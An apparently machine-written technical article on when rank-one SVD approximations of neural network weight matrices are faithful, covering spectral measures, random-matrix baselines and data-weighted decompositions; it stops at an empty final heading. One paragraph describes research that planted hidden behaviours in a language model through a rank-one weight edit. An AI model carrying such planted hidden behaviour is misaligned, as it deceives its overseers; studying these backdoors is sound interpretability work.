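# When low-rank approximations of neural network weight matrices are faithful

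## What does it mean to treat a weight matrix as rank one?

Much of a neural network's computation consists of multiplying lists of numbers by tables of numbers called weight matrices. Training sets the entries of these matrices, but the entries come with no explanation of what they do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to recover a network's algorithm from its parts, therefore look for simpler stand-ins for the matrices. To make a low-rank approximation, they split a matrix into simple pieces, keep the strongest few and drop the rest. A rank-one approximation keeps only the strongest piece, and researchers infer the network's computation from that piece alone. Whether that inference is correct depends on what the dropped pieces were doing.

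### The singular value decomposition

A weight matrix W with m rows and n columns maps a vector x of n numbers to a vector Wx of m numbers. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, with the weights given by one row of W. The map is linear, so doubling x doubles Wx. For example, the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) maps (x1, x2) to (3x1, 4x1 + 5x2), so its first output doesn't depend on x2.

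The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. Each piece has a strength σ, called a singular value, an input direction v and an output direction u. The directions have length one, the input directions are all perpendicular to each other, and so are the output directions. By convention σ1 is the largest singular value and σ2 the next. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) gives the action on an input as

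Wx = σ1 u1 (v1·x) + σ2 u2 (v2·x) + …

The first piece measures how much of x lies along v1, multiplies that amount by σ1, and outputs u1 scaled by the result. Every other piece does the same with its own vectors and singular value, and the matrix's output is the sum.

For the small example the pieces come out by hand. Multiplying the transpose of W by W gives a matrix with rows (25, 20) and (20, 25). It stretches the direction (1, 1) by 45 and the direction (1, −1) by 5, without turning either. Those are the two input directions, once scaled to length one, and the singular values are the square roots of the stretches: σ1 ≈ 6.71 and σ2 ≈ 2.24. W sends (1, 1) to (3, 9) and (1, −1) to (3, −1), which fixes the output directions. Multiplied out, the decomposition is

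```
[ 3  0 ]     [ 1.5  1.5 ]     [  1.5  -1.5 ]
[ 4  5 ]  =  [ 4.5  4.5 ]  +  [ -0.5   0.5 ]
```

The first matrix on the right is the leading component, and keeping it alone is the rank-one approximation.

### One direction in, one direction out

Everything the leading component takes from its input is a single number, here x1 + x2. Whatever the input, the output lies along (1, 3). Interpreters say that such a matrix reads one direction and writes one direction, and this is why they want it. Two vectors and a strength replace a whole table, and each vector invites a question one can hope to answer: which inputs lie far along the read direction, and what does the rest of the network do with the write direction? The explainer *Six (and a half) intuitions for SVD* compares each piece to a neuron, which also has an input direction and an output direction. A neuron, though, applies a nonlinear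 function between the two, and a transformer layer usually has about four times as many neurons as input dimensions, so their directions cannot all be perpendicular. (Whether singular directions mean anything to a human reader is an empirical matter, separate from the algebra.)

Some researchers build rank-one matrices on purpose. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) describes hidden behaviours planted in a language model by adding a rank-one matrix to a single weight matrix in layer 42. The added matrix is defined by a read vector of 5,120 numbers and a write vector of 17,408, whereas an unrestricted change to the same weight matrix would have about 89 million independent entries. The input affects only how much of the write vector is added to the weight matrix's output.

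Even this clean case has two complications. First, flipping the signs of both vectors leaves the matrix unchanged, so the matrix alone does not determine which end of the read direction counts as "on". The experimenters tried both signs and used their knowledge of the planted target to keep the better one, so they treat their scores as upper bounds. Second, the layer multiplies the write vector, entry by entry, by a gate that depends on the input. The one-direction description is therefore exact for the added matrix but not for the layer's full output.

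### The best approximation, and best at what

Truncation means keeping the k largest components and setting the others to zero. Judging how close the result is to the original requires a measure of distance between matrices, and two are standard. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector, which equals σ1.

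By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, no matrix of rank k or less is closer to W than the rank-k truncation in either the spectral or the Frobenius norm. The truncation's error is the first dropped singular value in the spectral norm, and the square root of the sum of the squares of all the dropped singular values in the Frobenius norm. *The Singular Value Decomposition, Applications and Beyond* (2015) credits Eckart and Young (1936) with the Frobenius case and Mirsky (1960) with the extension to every norm that rotations leave unchanged.

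For k = 1, no rank-one matrix approximates W better in the spectral norm than the truncation does. The output of a rank-one matrix B depends only on the input's component along one direction, so the plane spanned by v1 and v2 contains a unit vector z that B sends to zero. W maps every unit vector in that plane to a vector of length at least σ2, so Wz and Bz differ by at least σ2. The truncation's output differs from W's by at most σ2 on any unit vector. So in the worked example, no rank-one matrix is closer than 2.24 to the original in this norm.

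The best rank-one approximation of a matrix can still be a poor one. The two-by-two identity matrix has two singular values of 1, so its best rank-one approximation has a spectral error of 1, the same as replacing the matrix with zeros, and the choice of which direction to keep is arbitrary. The theorem is useful only when σ1 is much larger than the other singular values, and there are several competing ways to measure how much larger it is.

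The theorem concerns only the matrix, not its inputs or the rest of the network. The spectral norm measures the error in the worst input direction, even if no actual input points that way. The Frobenius norm corresponds to the average squared error on inputs spread evenly in all directions, but the vectors inside a trained network may not be spread that way. The theorem also doesn't account for the nonlinear function that often follows the matrix, which can erase a large error or turn a small one into a different result. Later layers may depend on the component that truncation removed, or they may be unaffected by its loss.

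### The matrices that researchers decompose

Most of this work concerns transformers, the networks behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and keeps one vector per token. These vectors are called the residual stream, and each layer takes them as input and adds to them. The simplest object to decompose is a single weight matrix from one layer.

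Attention heads, which move information from one token to another, require more care. A head's query and key matrices determine where it attends, and its value and output matrices determine what it moves. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) pointed out in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* that these four matrices matter only in pairs. The query-key matrix is the transpose of the query weights times the key weights, and the value-output matrix is the output weights times the value weights. In their small models, a typical head works with 64 dimensions inside a residual stream of 768. The architecture therefore limits both 768-by-768 products to a rank of at most 64, but it does not reduce them to rank one.

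Decomposing the factors of a product separately is not equivalent to decomposing the product. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *SVD-Attention* that compressing the query and key weights separately leaves their product, which the head uses, unconstrained. The order of the factors also matters. Elhage and colleagues corrected a diagram of which heads feed which because their software had reordered a chain of matrices, which preserves the eigenvalues but changes the singular values. The corrected diagram showed connections that the first had missed.

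One can also multiply the query-key and value-output matrices by the embedding matrix, which turns a token into its first vector, and the unembedding matrix, which turns the last vector into a score for every possible next token. The query-key matrix then has one entry for each pair of tokens, and the value-output matrix shows how attending to one token changes another's score as the next token. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each matrix has about 2.5 billion entries but still has rank at most 64. These matrices can expose odd behaviour. In a one-layer model, a head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" more likely, because each of its two matrices relates only two of the three words. But multiplying by the embeddings changes the singular values, so a component that dominates in one version may not dominate in the other.

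The last kind of matrix is the weight update, which is the weight matrix after fine-tuning (further training on narrower data) minus the matrix before it. In LoRA, a popular method of efficient fine-tuning, the update is low-rank by design, whereas ordinary fine-tuning doesn't limit its rank. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (2026) writes the new matrix as W = W0 + (α/r)BA, where W0 stays frozen, α is a scaling constant, and B and A are thin matrices that hold the update to rank r. The paper also says that the resulting change in activations may have an effective rank well above r. This cannot be true of the adapter's direct output, because BAx always lies in the span of B's r columns, but it can be true of later activations, after nonlinear layers have acted. With r = 1, each update computes one number per token, which measures how far the input lies along the update's read vector (the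 single row of A). *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) trained such updates for seven matrices in every layer of Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct, on 1,000 reasoning transcripts from another model, and could then record these numbers for each input.

### How a query-key matrix scores two tokens

Most weight matrices map one vector to another, but an interaction matrix M scores a pair of vectors x and y by the bilinear form xᵀMy, where "bilinear" means linear in each vector separately. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) explains that an attention head forms a query from the current token's vector x and a key from another token's vector y, and that their dot product equals xᵀMy, where M is the query-key matrix. The head turns these scores into attention weights by dividing them by a constant and applying the softmax, which exponentiates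 them and scales the results to sum to one.

Replacing the matrix with its SVD expands the score into σ1(u1·x)(v1·y) + σ2(u2·x)(v2·y) + …. In the first term, both singular vectors now take dot products with inputs, u1 with x on the query side and v1 with y on the key side.

Let M be the same matrix as before, with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5). A current token with vector (0, 1) gives a score of 4 to a token at (1, 0) and 5 to a token at (0, 1). Leaving out the constant, the softmax turns these into attention weights of 27% and 73%. The rank-one approximation scores both at 4.5 and splits the attention evenly. For a current token at (1, 0), the true scores are 3 and 0, which reverses the preference, but the approximation again gives a tie. With any rank-one matrix, the score is a number from the query side times a number from the key side, so all current tokens must rank the others in the same order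 or its reverse.

In real models, layer normalisation rescales each vector before it enters the head, by a factor that varies from token to token. Elhage and colleagues leave this factor out of the product. Position also matters. O'Desky (2026) explains in *On attention heads and bilinear forms* that rotary position embedding, a widely used scheme, gives a head a different bilinear form for every distance between tokens, so a single matrix M describes only distance zero.

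The phrase "near rank one" can mislead, because a matrix can resemble a rank-one matrix in one statistic and still lose most of its content when truncated to rank one. O'Desky computed a summary of the query-key matrices in fourteen language models, based on their symmetric and antisymmetric parts. In all but one model, the summaries clustered near those of rank-one matrices. But the matrices generally have a large effective rank, and the summaries of randomly initialised matrices cluster in the same place.

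### Four levels of faithfulness

To call an approximation faithful is to say that it agrees with the original network, and there are four levels at which it might:

- Matrix entries: the two tables of numbers are close, in a norm such as Frobenius or spectral.
- Outputs on data: the two matrices give nearly the same results on the inputs that the network actually feeds them.
- Behaviour: the whole network makes the same predictions with either matrix in place.
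- Mechanism: the approximation gets its results in the same way, from the same parts of the input.

Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next, as the worked example shows for entries and outputs. The leading component accounts for 90% of the sum of squared entries in the original matrix. But if all the inputs lie along (1, −1), the original returns multiples of (3, −1) while the approximation always returns zero.

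An approximation whose outputs are close to the original's can still change the network's behaviour. Suppose the last layer scores "Paris" at 10.0 and "Lyon" at 9.9 as the next word. Errors of about one percent in these scores are enough to reverse their order, and the network then outputs "Lyon" instead of "Paris".

Conversely, dropping a component can change a matrix's entries and the attention scores a good deal without changing the attention weights. Sanyal and colleagues describe components of a query-key matrix that have large singular values but along which all tokens look alike. In a model without rotary position embeddings, such a component adds the same constant to every score in a given softmax, and the softmax cancels it.

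A rank-one approximation can preserve a network's behaviour without preserving its mechanism. If x1 and x2 are equal in all the data, the rank-one approximation of the earlier matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5) is exact on all of these inputs, so the network's predictions stay the same. But the original matrix computes its first output as 3x1, while the approximation computes it as 1.5x1 + 1.5x2. Someone relying on the approximation would wrongly conclude that the first output depends equally on both inputs. Changing x2 alone would reveal the mistake, because the original's first output would not change.

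## Which spectral measures are used to call a matrix effectively rank one, and do they agree?

Researchers have at least seven statistics for how far σ1 stands above the other singular values. Take a matrix with one singular value of 10 and one hundred of 1. The squared singular values, whose sum is the energy of the matrix, add up to 200, and half of that comes from the leading component. The seven statistics give very different pictures of this spectrum:

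| Measure | Formula | Value here | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap ratio | σ1 / σ2 | 10 | How much stronger is the leading component than the next? |
| Energy share | σ1² / Σσᵢ² | 50% | How much of the sum of squared entries does it hold? |
| Share of the sum | σ1 / Σσᵢ | 9% | How much of the total strength does it hold? |
| Stable rank | Σσᵢ² / σ1² | 2 | How many components as strong as the first would hold the same energy? |
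| Participation ratio | (Σσᵢ²)² / Σσᵢ⁴ | 4.0 | How many equal components would have energy this concentrated? |
| Entropy effective rank | exp(−Σpᵢ ln pᵢ), with pᵢ = σᵢ / Σσⱼ | 89 | How many equal components would have the same entropy? |
| Components for 90% (95%) of the energy | smallest sufficient k | 81 (91) | How many must one keep to lose at most 10% (5%)? |

### Why the numbers differ

The gap ratio depends only on the two largest singular values. Its inverse is the spectral error of the rank-one truncation relative to the spectral norm of the whole matrix. For a matrix with one strong component and a hundred weak ones whose singular values are a tenth as large, this error is 10%, so on a unit input the rank-one approximation is never off by more than a tenth of the largest possible output. But its relative Frobenius error is 71%, because the hundred weak components together hold as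 much energy as the strong one.

The energy share and the stable rank are inverses of each other, so they carry the same information. Both ignore how the remaining energy is divided. A matrix with two singular values of 10 and no others also has an energy share of 50% and a stable rank of 2, but its gap ratio is 1. The share of the sum differs between this matrix (50%) and the one with the long tail (9%), but it also ignores how the rest of the sum is divided. The stable rank is popular partly because it takes little computation. A post on the mathematics blog kexue.fm points out that its numerator is the sum of the matrix's squared entries, so σ1 is the only singular value needed.

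The participation ratio and the entropy effective rank use the whole spectrum, and both belong to a family based on Rényi entropy. Scale the singular values, or their squares, to fractions pᵢ that sum to one, and compute (Σpᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q)). The result is a number of components, and a higher order q gives more weight to the large ones. Order 0 counts the nonzero singular values, order 1 (as a limit) gives the exponential of the ordinary entropy, and infinite order looks only at the largest fraction. driada's *Effective Dimensionality Estimation*, a page of documentation for a data-analysis package, lets the user choose the order and sets it to 2 by default. For the same spectrum the family gives:

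| Order | Fractions of σᵢ | Fractions of σᵢ² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 101 | 101 |
| 1 | 89 (entropy effective rank) | 20 |
| 2 | 60.5 | 4.0 (participation ratio) |
| infinite | 11 (inverse of the share of the sum) | 2 (stable rank) |

An "effective rank" quoted without its order and its fractions could therefore be almost anything for a matrix with a long tail.

Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed the entropy version because numerical methods cannot easily minimise an integer. They proved that it lies between 1 and the ordinary rank, and that it equals the ordinary rank only if all the nonzero singular values are equal. Transposing the matrix, rotating it or multiplying it by a constant does not change its effective rank. In one of their examples, a four-by-four correlation matrix with a single parameter ρ has an effective rank of about 1.5 at ρ = 0.9, although its ordinary rank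 is still 4.

They also interpreted the effective rank as the average number of directions that matter in a random vector, based on an earlier result by Campbell about how many coefficients are needed to describe one. Their derivation treats the singular values as the vector's variances along perpendicular directions, which does not quite fit a weight matrix. If the inputs are spread evenly in all directions, the variance of the output along uᵢ is σᵢ², not σᵢ. The effective rank of the outputs is then the 20 in the second column, and the usual entropy effective rank of 89 gives the tail too much weight.

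The number of components needed to capture a given percentage of the energy depends on the percentage chosen. The count is 91 at 95%, 81 at 90% and 1 at 50%. It also does not show how the energy is distributed among the components that are kept.

Which of two matrices is closer to rank one can even depend on the measure. The two-by-two matrix from the previous section, with singular values of about 6.71 and 2.24, has a gap ratio of 3 and an energy share of 90%. It is further from rank one than the matrix with the long tail by gap ratio, but much closer by energy share.

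Some inferences from one measure to another are safe, though. An energy share of s forces the gap ratio to be at least √(s/(1−s)), so 90% implies at least 3, and 99% implies almost 10. In the other direction the number of components matters. With r nonzero singular values, a gap ratio of g guarantees an energy share of only g²/(g² + r − 1). A gap ratio of 10 thus guarantees 61% in an attention head with 64 dimensions, but only 2.4% in a full-rank matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. (At 64 dimensions, a gap ratio of 620, which one toy transformer reaches, guarantees more than 99.9%.)

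### What a matrix without learned structure looks like

These numbers are hard to judge without knowing their values for an untrained matrix. The usual baseline is a matrix of independent random entries with mean zero and standard deviation s, whose spectrum the Marchenko-Pastur law describes. If the matrix has m rows and n columns, with m no larger than n and both large, the singular values fill the range from s(√n − √m) to s(√n + √m). Researchers call these values the bulk and the upper end of the range the edge. For a square matrix, the bulk runs from 0 to 2s√n.

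The law gives a baseline for every measure in the table. A random 768-by-768 matrix has a gap ratio barely above 1, a stable rank of about 192, a participation ratio of about 384 and an entropy effective rank of about 618. An entropy effective rank of 600 in a trained matrix of that shape is below 768, but it is so close to the random baseline that it is not evidence that learning has concentrated the matrix in a few directions.

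Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024), in *Small Singular Values Matter*, compared this baseline with the weights of three language models, BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. In all three, the query matrices had larger outliers above the edge than the attention-output matrices, which stayed close to the random spectrum. In the layer they examined most closely, the key and value matrices of Pythia and Llama also had clear outliers. (They found structure below the lower end of the bulk as well.)

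An outlier above the edge shows only that the matrix departs from the baseline, so the team also compared singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs. In one BERT matrix, the outliers' input singular vectors had dot products above 0.5 with one of these directions. Random directions in 768 dimensions would give a highest dot product of little more than 0.1. The dot products were considerably lower for singular vectors within the bulk. The outliers therefore probably reflect what the model learned about its data.

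One drawback of their fit is that it estimates s from all the entries of the trained matrix, so a strong component raises both the estimate and the edge it has to clear. Suppose the matrix with one singular value of 10 and one hundred of 1 has 101 rows and columns. The fitted edge is 2.8, but it would be 2.0 without the leading component. The leading component clears both edges, but a component of strength 2.5 in the same matrix would count as signal only with the lower edge.

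The same spectrum also shows that a component can lie below the edge without being random. Random singular values would spread out between 0 and 2, but here one hundred of them are exactly 1, which means that the matrix preserves all lengths within a 100-dimensional space.

### When a planted component becomes visible

If training adds a weak enough rank-one component to a random matrix, the largest singular value does not change noticeably. Baik, Ben Arous and Péché (2005), in *Phase transition of the largest eigenvalue for non-null complex sample covariance matrices*, proved a similar result for covariance matrices estimated from data. They assumed that the true variance is 1 in all but a few directions. With as many samples as variables, the largest estimated variance separates from the bulk only if the true variance in some direction is above 2.

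Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi (2011) derived the corresponding rule for singular values in *The singular values and vectors of low rank perturbations*. For a square matrix, with all singular values measured in units of s√n, the edge is at 2. If the strength θ of the planted component is at most 1, the largest singular value stays at the edge. If θ is greater than 1, it moves to θ + 1/θ. The singular vectors change at the same threshold. Below it, the leading singular vector of the sum is essentially orthogonal to the planted one, and above it the squared dot product between the two is 1 − 1/θ².

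A component can therefore be visible and still have unreliable directions. At θ = 1.1, the singular value is 2.009, just outside the bulk, but the squared dot product is only 0.17, so the singular vector is mostly noise. At θ = 3, the squared dot product is 0.89.

When the matrix is not square, the estimated direction is more reliable in the smaller dimension. For a 64 by 768 matrix, the shape of an attention head's query weights, with a planted component of θ = 1, the squared dot product between the estimated and planted directions is 0.85 in the head's 64 dimensions but only 0.46 in the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Interpretability researchers usually want to read the residual stream direction.

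The threshold also depends on the kind of noise. Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi give the example of a random rotation, whose singular values all equal 1. Adding a rank-one component of any strength raises the largest singular value, and a strength of 0.1 raises it to about 1.05. Some networks start training from matrices like this, and the Marchenko-Pastur edge is the wrong baseline for them.

*The Optimal Hard Threshold for Singular Values is 4/sqrt(3)* (Gavish and Donoho, 2013) shows that keeping every visible component does not minimize the squared error in recovering the planted matrix. Dropping a component with planted singular value θ adds θ² to the error. Keeping it adds y² + θ² − 2yθ(1 − 1/θ²), where y = θ + 1/θ is the observed singular value and the factor 1 − 1/θ² measures how well the observed directions match the planted ones. Keeping it gives a smaller error only if y < 2θ(1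 − 1/θ²), which simplifies to θ > √3. At θ = √3, y is 4/√3, or about 2.31. Components with observed singular values between 2 and 2.31 are real, but their directions are so noisy that including them makes the estimate worse.

For other shapes, the cutoff changes along with the edge. With half as many rows as columns, the cutoff is 1.98 and the edge is 1.71. If s is unknown, the cutoff for square matrices is 2.858 times the median singular value, which a few large outliers hardly affect. Many people instead plot the singular values in decreasing order and cut where the curve bends. Gavish and Donoho point out that the bend lies at the edge of the bulk, so this method keeps the components that do harm. Even truncating at the true rank has a worse guarantee than their cutoff, by a factor of 5/3 for square matrices.

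All of this assumes that the matrix consists of a few planted components plus structureless noise. Like the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, it concerns only the matrix, not its inputs or the later layers.

### Thresholds on trained networks

Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, tested such thresholds on three small image classifiers (a plain fully connected network, LeNet and AlexNet), each trained on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs). They compared two ways of estimating the noise level. BEMA fits the Marchenko-Pastur law to the middle 60% of the singular values. The other method smooths the histogram of singular values and fits the law to the resulting curve.

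The true signal in a real network is unknown, so each threshold was scored with the formula of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi. The score is the predicted squared dot product between observed and true singular vectors, averaged over the components above the threshold, with more weight on those far above it. The formula was accurate on artificial matrices with known components. For components of strengths 3 and 2 in a 100-by-200 matrix, it predicted squared dot products of 0.939 and 0.860, and the true values were 0.940 and 0.859.

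The two methods agreed fairly well. In the first layer of the fully connected network, whose matrix has 1,024 singular values, they counted 51 and 47 outliers after training on MNIST, and 226 and 260 after training on CIFAR-10. The scores were nearly the same for both. No layer in their results had fewer than 10 outliers, so by this test none of these matrices is close to rank one. (In AlexNet's fully connected layers the count was 10 or 11 on both datasets. Both have ten classes, which may not be a coincidence.)

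Nishikawa and colleagues also kept more and more components of one layer and recorded the score and the network's accuracy at each step. The two had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.93. Any two quantities that both rise as components are added will correlate, so this result does not show that the threshold is in the right place.

A more direct test is to remove every component inside the bulk. When Nishikawa and colleagues did this in the fully connected network on MNIST, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 94.2%. The network kept most of its accuracy, but its error rate more than tripled, so the components that the theory classes as noise evidently contributed somewhat to its performance.

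They prefer a corrected edge to Gavish and Donoho's cutoff because a random singular value can exceed the theoretical limit in a matrix of finite size. But the correction is tiny. For a 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, it raises the edge from 2 to about 2.003, well below Gavish and Donoho's 2.31, so noise is more likely to exceed the corrected edge and be counted as signal. The choice of networks matters more. The experiments cover only models for which statistical tests had rejected a heavy-tailed spectrum, in which large singular values thin out gradually and no clear edge separates them from the bulk. Larger networks often have such spectra, and the edge of a fitted bulk is a much less natural cutoff for them.

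### Large singular values without interesting structure

A dominant component sometimes corresponds to something the network learned. *Singular Value Representation* (Meller and Berkouk, 2023) found such components in each of four VGG image classifiers, where the leading components of successive layers formed a chain. Meller and Berkouk measured each link by the squared dot product between one layer's output direction and the next layer's input direction, which averages 1/n for random directions in n dimensions. The chain responded to the outlines of objects. In the layer they showed, the leading component's response over 1,000 images resembled the output of a standard edge detector more than any other component's did.

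That evidence came from the links between layers and from the images, not from the size of σ1. A large σ1 can also come from something less interesting, such as a nonzero average entry. Adding the same number μ to every entry of an m-by-n matrix adds a rank-one matrix with singular value μ√(mn). This grows faster than the edge of the bulk as the matrix gets larger, so in a large matrix even a small average can produce a singular value outside the bulk. For a 768-by-768 matrix, the threshold of Benaych-Georges and Nadakuditi implies that this happens once μ exceeds 3.6% of the entries' standard deviation.

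A 768-by-768 matrix of random numbers between 0 and 1 is an extreme case. It has a gap ratio of about 24, an energy share of 75% and a stable rank of 1.33, but only because its entries are all positive. This shows in the leading singular vectors, whose entries are all nearly equal. The dominant component therefore adds roughly the same amount to every output, in proportion to the sum of the inputs. If the preceding layer has already subtracted the mean from its vectors, as some kinds of normalisation do, that sum is zero and the component contributes almost nothing.

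Multiplying random matrices also produces a dominant singular value. Several of the matrices stretch some directions and several shrink others, so the singular values of the product spread out. For a product of L large square random matrices, each scaled to preserve the length of an average input, the square of the largest singular value is (L+1)^(L+1)/L^L. At width 768, the stable rank falls from 192 for one matrix to 114 for two and 27 for ten, and with enough matrices the product approaches rank one. A product of weight matrices should therefore be compared with a product of random matrices of the same shapes.

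For an attention head the effect is milder, because the query and key weights are much wider than they are tall. If the head has 64 dimensions and the residual stream has 768, the largest singular value of a random query or key matrix is less than twice the smallest. The product of the two random matrices has a stable rank of at least 23 out of 64, so a trained head with a stable rank near 1 is far from the random baseline.

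Rescaling is the most troublesome of these artefacts, because it can change the spectrum by an arbitrary amount without changing the network's function. A ReLU neuron outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise, so multiplying its incoming weights and bias by 100 makes its output exactly 100 times as large. Dividing its outgoing weights by 100 then leaves the next layer's input unchanged.

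Suppose a layer has 100 such neurons whose incoming weight vectors have length one and are perpendicular to each other. All 100 singular values equal 1, the gap ratio is 1 and the stable rank is 100. Rescaling one neuron gives the first matrix one singular value of 100 and ninety-nine of 1. Its gap ratio is then 100, its energy share 99% and its stable rank 1.01, so it counts as effectively rank one by nearly every measure. Yet truncating it to the leading component would set the incoming weights of the other 99 neurons to zero, even though those neurons matter as much as they did before the rescaling.

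Meller and Berkouk note that in most ReLU classifiers, multiplying a whole layer's weights by a positive number leaves the predicted class unchanged. It also leaves every measure in the table unchanged, since all of them are ratios. Scaling single neurons, however, changes the ratios and usually changes the directions of the singular vectors too. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, discourages extreme imbalances during training, but it does not determine one correct scale for comparing neurons. To check whether a dominant singular value is an artefact of neuron scaling, one can rescale every neuron so that its incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length, then recompute the spectrum.

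Query and key weights have even more freedom, because no ReLU stands between them. Multiplying the query weights by any invertible matrix A and the key weights by the transpose of its inverse leaves the query-key matrix unchanged. In a head without rotary position embeddings or extra normalisation, the attention scores therefore stay the same, even if A is chosen to make the query weights almost rank one or to give them a flat spectrum. Rotary embeddings restrict the choice of A, but they still allow a separate scale for each pair of dimensions that they rotate together. Only the spectrum of the product, and not a large singular value in the query weights alone, can therefore show whether the head compares tokens along one direction.

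## When does a dominant singular value guarantee a small error in the output?

The error of a rank-one approximation depends on the input, and the singular values alone determine only its maximum for a given input length. For an input x, the error is at most σ2‖x‖, where σ2 is the spectral error of the truncation. This bound holds because the dropped components have input directions perpendicular to one another, as are their output directions, and none has a singular value above σ2.

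This bound limits the absolute error, not the error relative to the true output, which may itself be small. For example, W = diag(10, 1) has a gap ratio of 10 and an energy share of 99%. On the input (0.01, 1), the true output is (0.1, 1), but the rank-one approximation returns (0.1, 0). The error has length 1, just within the bound, and the true output has length 1.005, so the relative error is about 99.5%.

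The relative error depends on the angle θ between x and the line through v1. The kept part of the output has length σ1‖x‖ cos θ, and the dropped part has length at most σ2‖x‖ sin θ. The ratio of the dropped length to the kept length is therefore at most t = tan θ / g, where g is the gap ratio. Since the two parts are perpendicular, the relative error is at most t/√(1 + t²). In the example, tan θ is 100, so t is 10 and the formula again gives 99.5%.

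With a gap ratio of 10, the relative error is at most 10% for any input within 45 degrees of v1. In two dimensions, half of all directions are that close to v1. But in 768 dimensions, a random direction is typically about 88 degrees from v1, and the bound rises to 94%. A gap ratio of 10 therefore guarantees little unless the network's inputs tend to align with v1.

### The best approximation for the actual inputs

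If typical inputs matter more than the worst one, it makes sense to minimise the expected squared error. Let C be the second-moment matrix of the inputs, whose entry in row i and column j is the average of xi times xj. For any candidate matrix B,

E‖Wx − Bx‖² = trace[(W − B) C (W − B)ᵀ] = ‖WC^½ − BC^½‖²

where C^½ is the symmetric matrix whose square is C, and the last norm is the Frobenius norm. If B has rank k or less, so does BC^½. By the Eckart-Young-Mirsky theorem, the error is smallest when BC^½ is the rank-k truncation of WC^½. Multiplying that truncation by the inverse of C^½ gives B. This is the data-weighted SVD, and its expected squared error is the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values of WC^½. The gap ratio and energy share of WC^½ therefore describe errors on data, which those of W do not.

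Suppose the inputs to W = diag(10, 1) are (±0.01, ±1), with all four sign combinations equally likely. Then C = diag(0.0001, 1) and WC^½ = diag(0.1, 1), so the leading component now comes from the second coordinate. The best rank-one approximation of W for these inputs is diag(0, 1), which is the component that plain truncation drops. Its relative output error on each input is about 10%, compared with 99.5% for plain truncation.

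The same solution can be computed without an inverse. *Swift-SVD* (2026) proves that the outputs of the best rank-k matrix on the data are the truncated SVD of the original outputs. For rank one, we can therefore find the main direction û of the outputs and project W onto it, which gives B = ûûᵀW. The output of B lies along û, scaled by the input's dot product with Wᵀû. Neither û nor Wᵀû is generally a singular vector of W, so an interpreter who switches to the data-weighted SVD will see different vectors, not just the old ones in a new order.

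Weighting each input coordinate separately is simpler, but it ignores correlations. *ASVD* (2023), a compression method designed to handle very large activations, scales each coordinate by its average absolute value before the decomposition. In the earlier example, the matrix has rows (3, 0) and (4, 5), and all inputs lie along (1, −1). Both coordinates have the same average absolute value, so this scaling doesn't change the rank-one approximation. The leading component still depends only on x1 + x2, which is zero for every input. Weighting by the full matrix C also accounts for the coordinates always having opposite signs, which makes the rank-one approximation exact on these inputs.

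In *SVD-LLM*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) proved the corresponding result for compressing language models. In their example of coordinate-wise scaling, dropping a component with singular value 0.1 causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping one with singular value 0.9 causes an error of 0.7. When the scaling uses the full second-moment matrix C, the error from dropping any one component equals its singular value. They use a triangular square root of C (the Cholesky factor) instead of the symmetric one. *Large Language Model Compression via the Nested Activation-Aware Decomposition* (2025) shows that the two square roots give the same approximation when the activations have full rank.

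### When the mean or a few tokens supply the leading component

The second-moment matrix C is the covariance matrix of the inputs plus μμᵀ, where μ is their mean. If the mean is large, it can produce the leading component of WC^½ by itself.

Suppose W is the identity matrix, which has a gap ratio of 1, and the inputs are (10, 1) and (10, −1). Then WC^½ = diag(10, 1), which has a gap ratio of 10 and an energy share of 99%. The best rank-one approximation returns (10, 0) for both inputs. The relative error is only 10% for each, but the approximation drops the second coordinate, which is the only difference between the inputs.

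The centred version avoids this by storing the average output Wμ as a constant and approximating only the deviations from it. Its output is Wμ + B(x − μ), and it uses the covariance matrix in place of C. In the example, it keeps the second coordinate and is exact. At the same rank, its squared error is never larger than the uncentred version's, because the constant can take any value. *Adaptive Feature-based Low-Rank Compression of Large Language Models via Bayesian Optimization* (2024) uses the mean and covariance of a layer's outputs in this way.

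Whether to use the centred or uncentred approximation depends on the question. If a later layer responds to the constant part, the uncentred approximation captures something the network uses. But a dominant component that is mostly the mean is not evidence that the outputs for different inputs differ mainly along one direction.

Centring does not solve the problem of a few very long input vectors. Suppose one token in a thousand has an input 100 times as long as the others, and all the long inputs point the same way. Each contributes 10,000 times as much to C as an ordinary token, so together they outweigh the ordinary tokens about ten to one. For the identity matrix, the rank-one approximation has a total squared error of at most about 9%, yet it can be almost entirely wrong on 999 of every 1,000 tokens. Subtracting the mean hardly helps, because the mean is only about a tenth as long as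 an ordinary input.

To check whether a few long input vectors dominate the result, one can compute the relative error for each token and look at the median, or leave out the longest inputs and see whether the leading direction changes. The problem is limited for many matrices in a transformer because a normalisation step has just brought their input vectors to similar lengths. The matrix applied to a layer's hidden neurons usually has no such step before it. ASVD's scaling is less sensitive to rare extremes because it averages absolute values rather than squares. In a coordinate whose usual size is 1, one value of 100 per thousand tokens raises the average absolute value by about 10% but more than triples the root mean square.

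### Are activations closer to low rank than weights?

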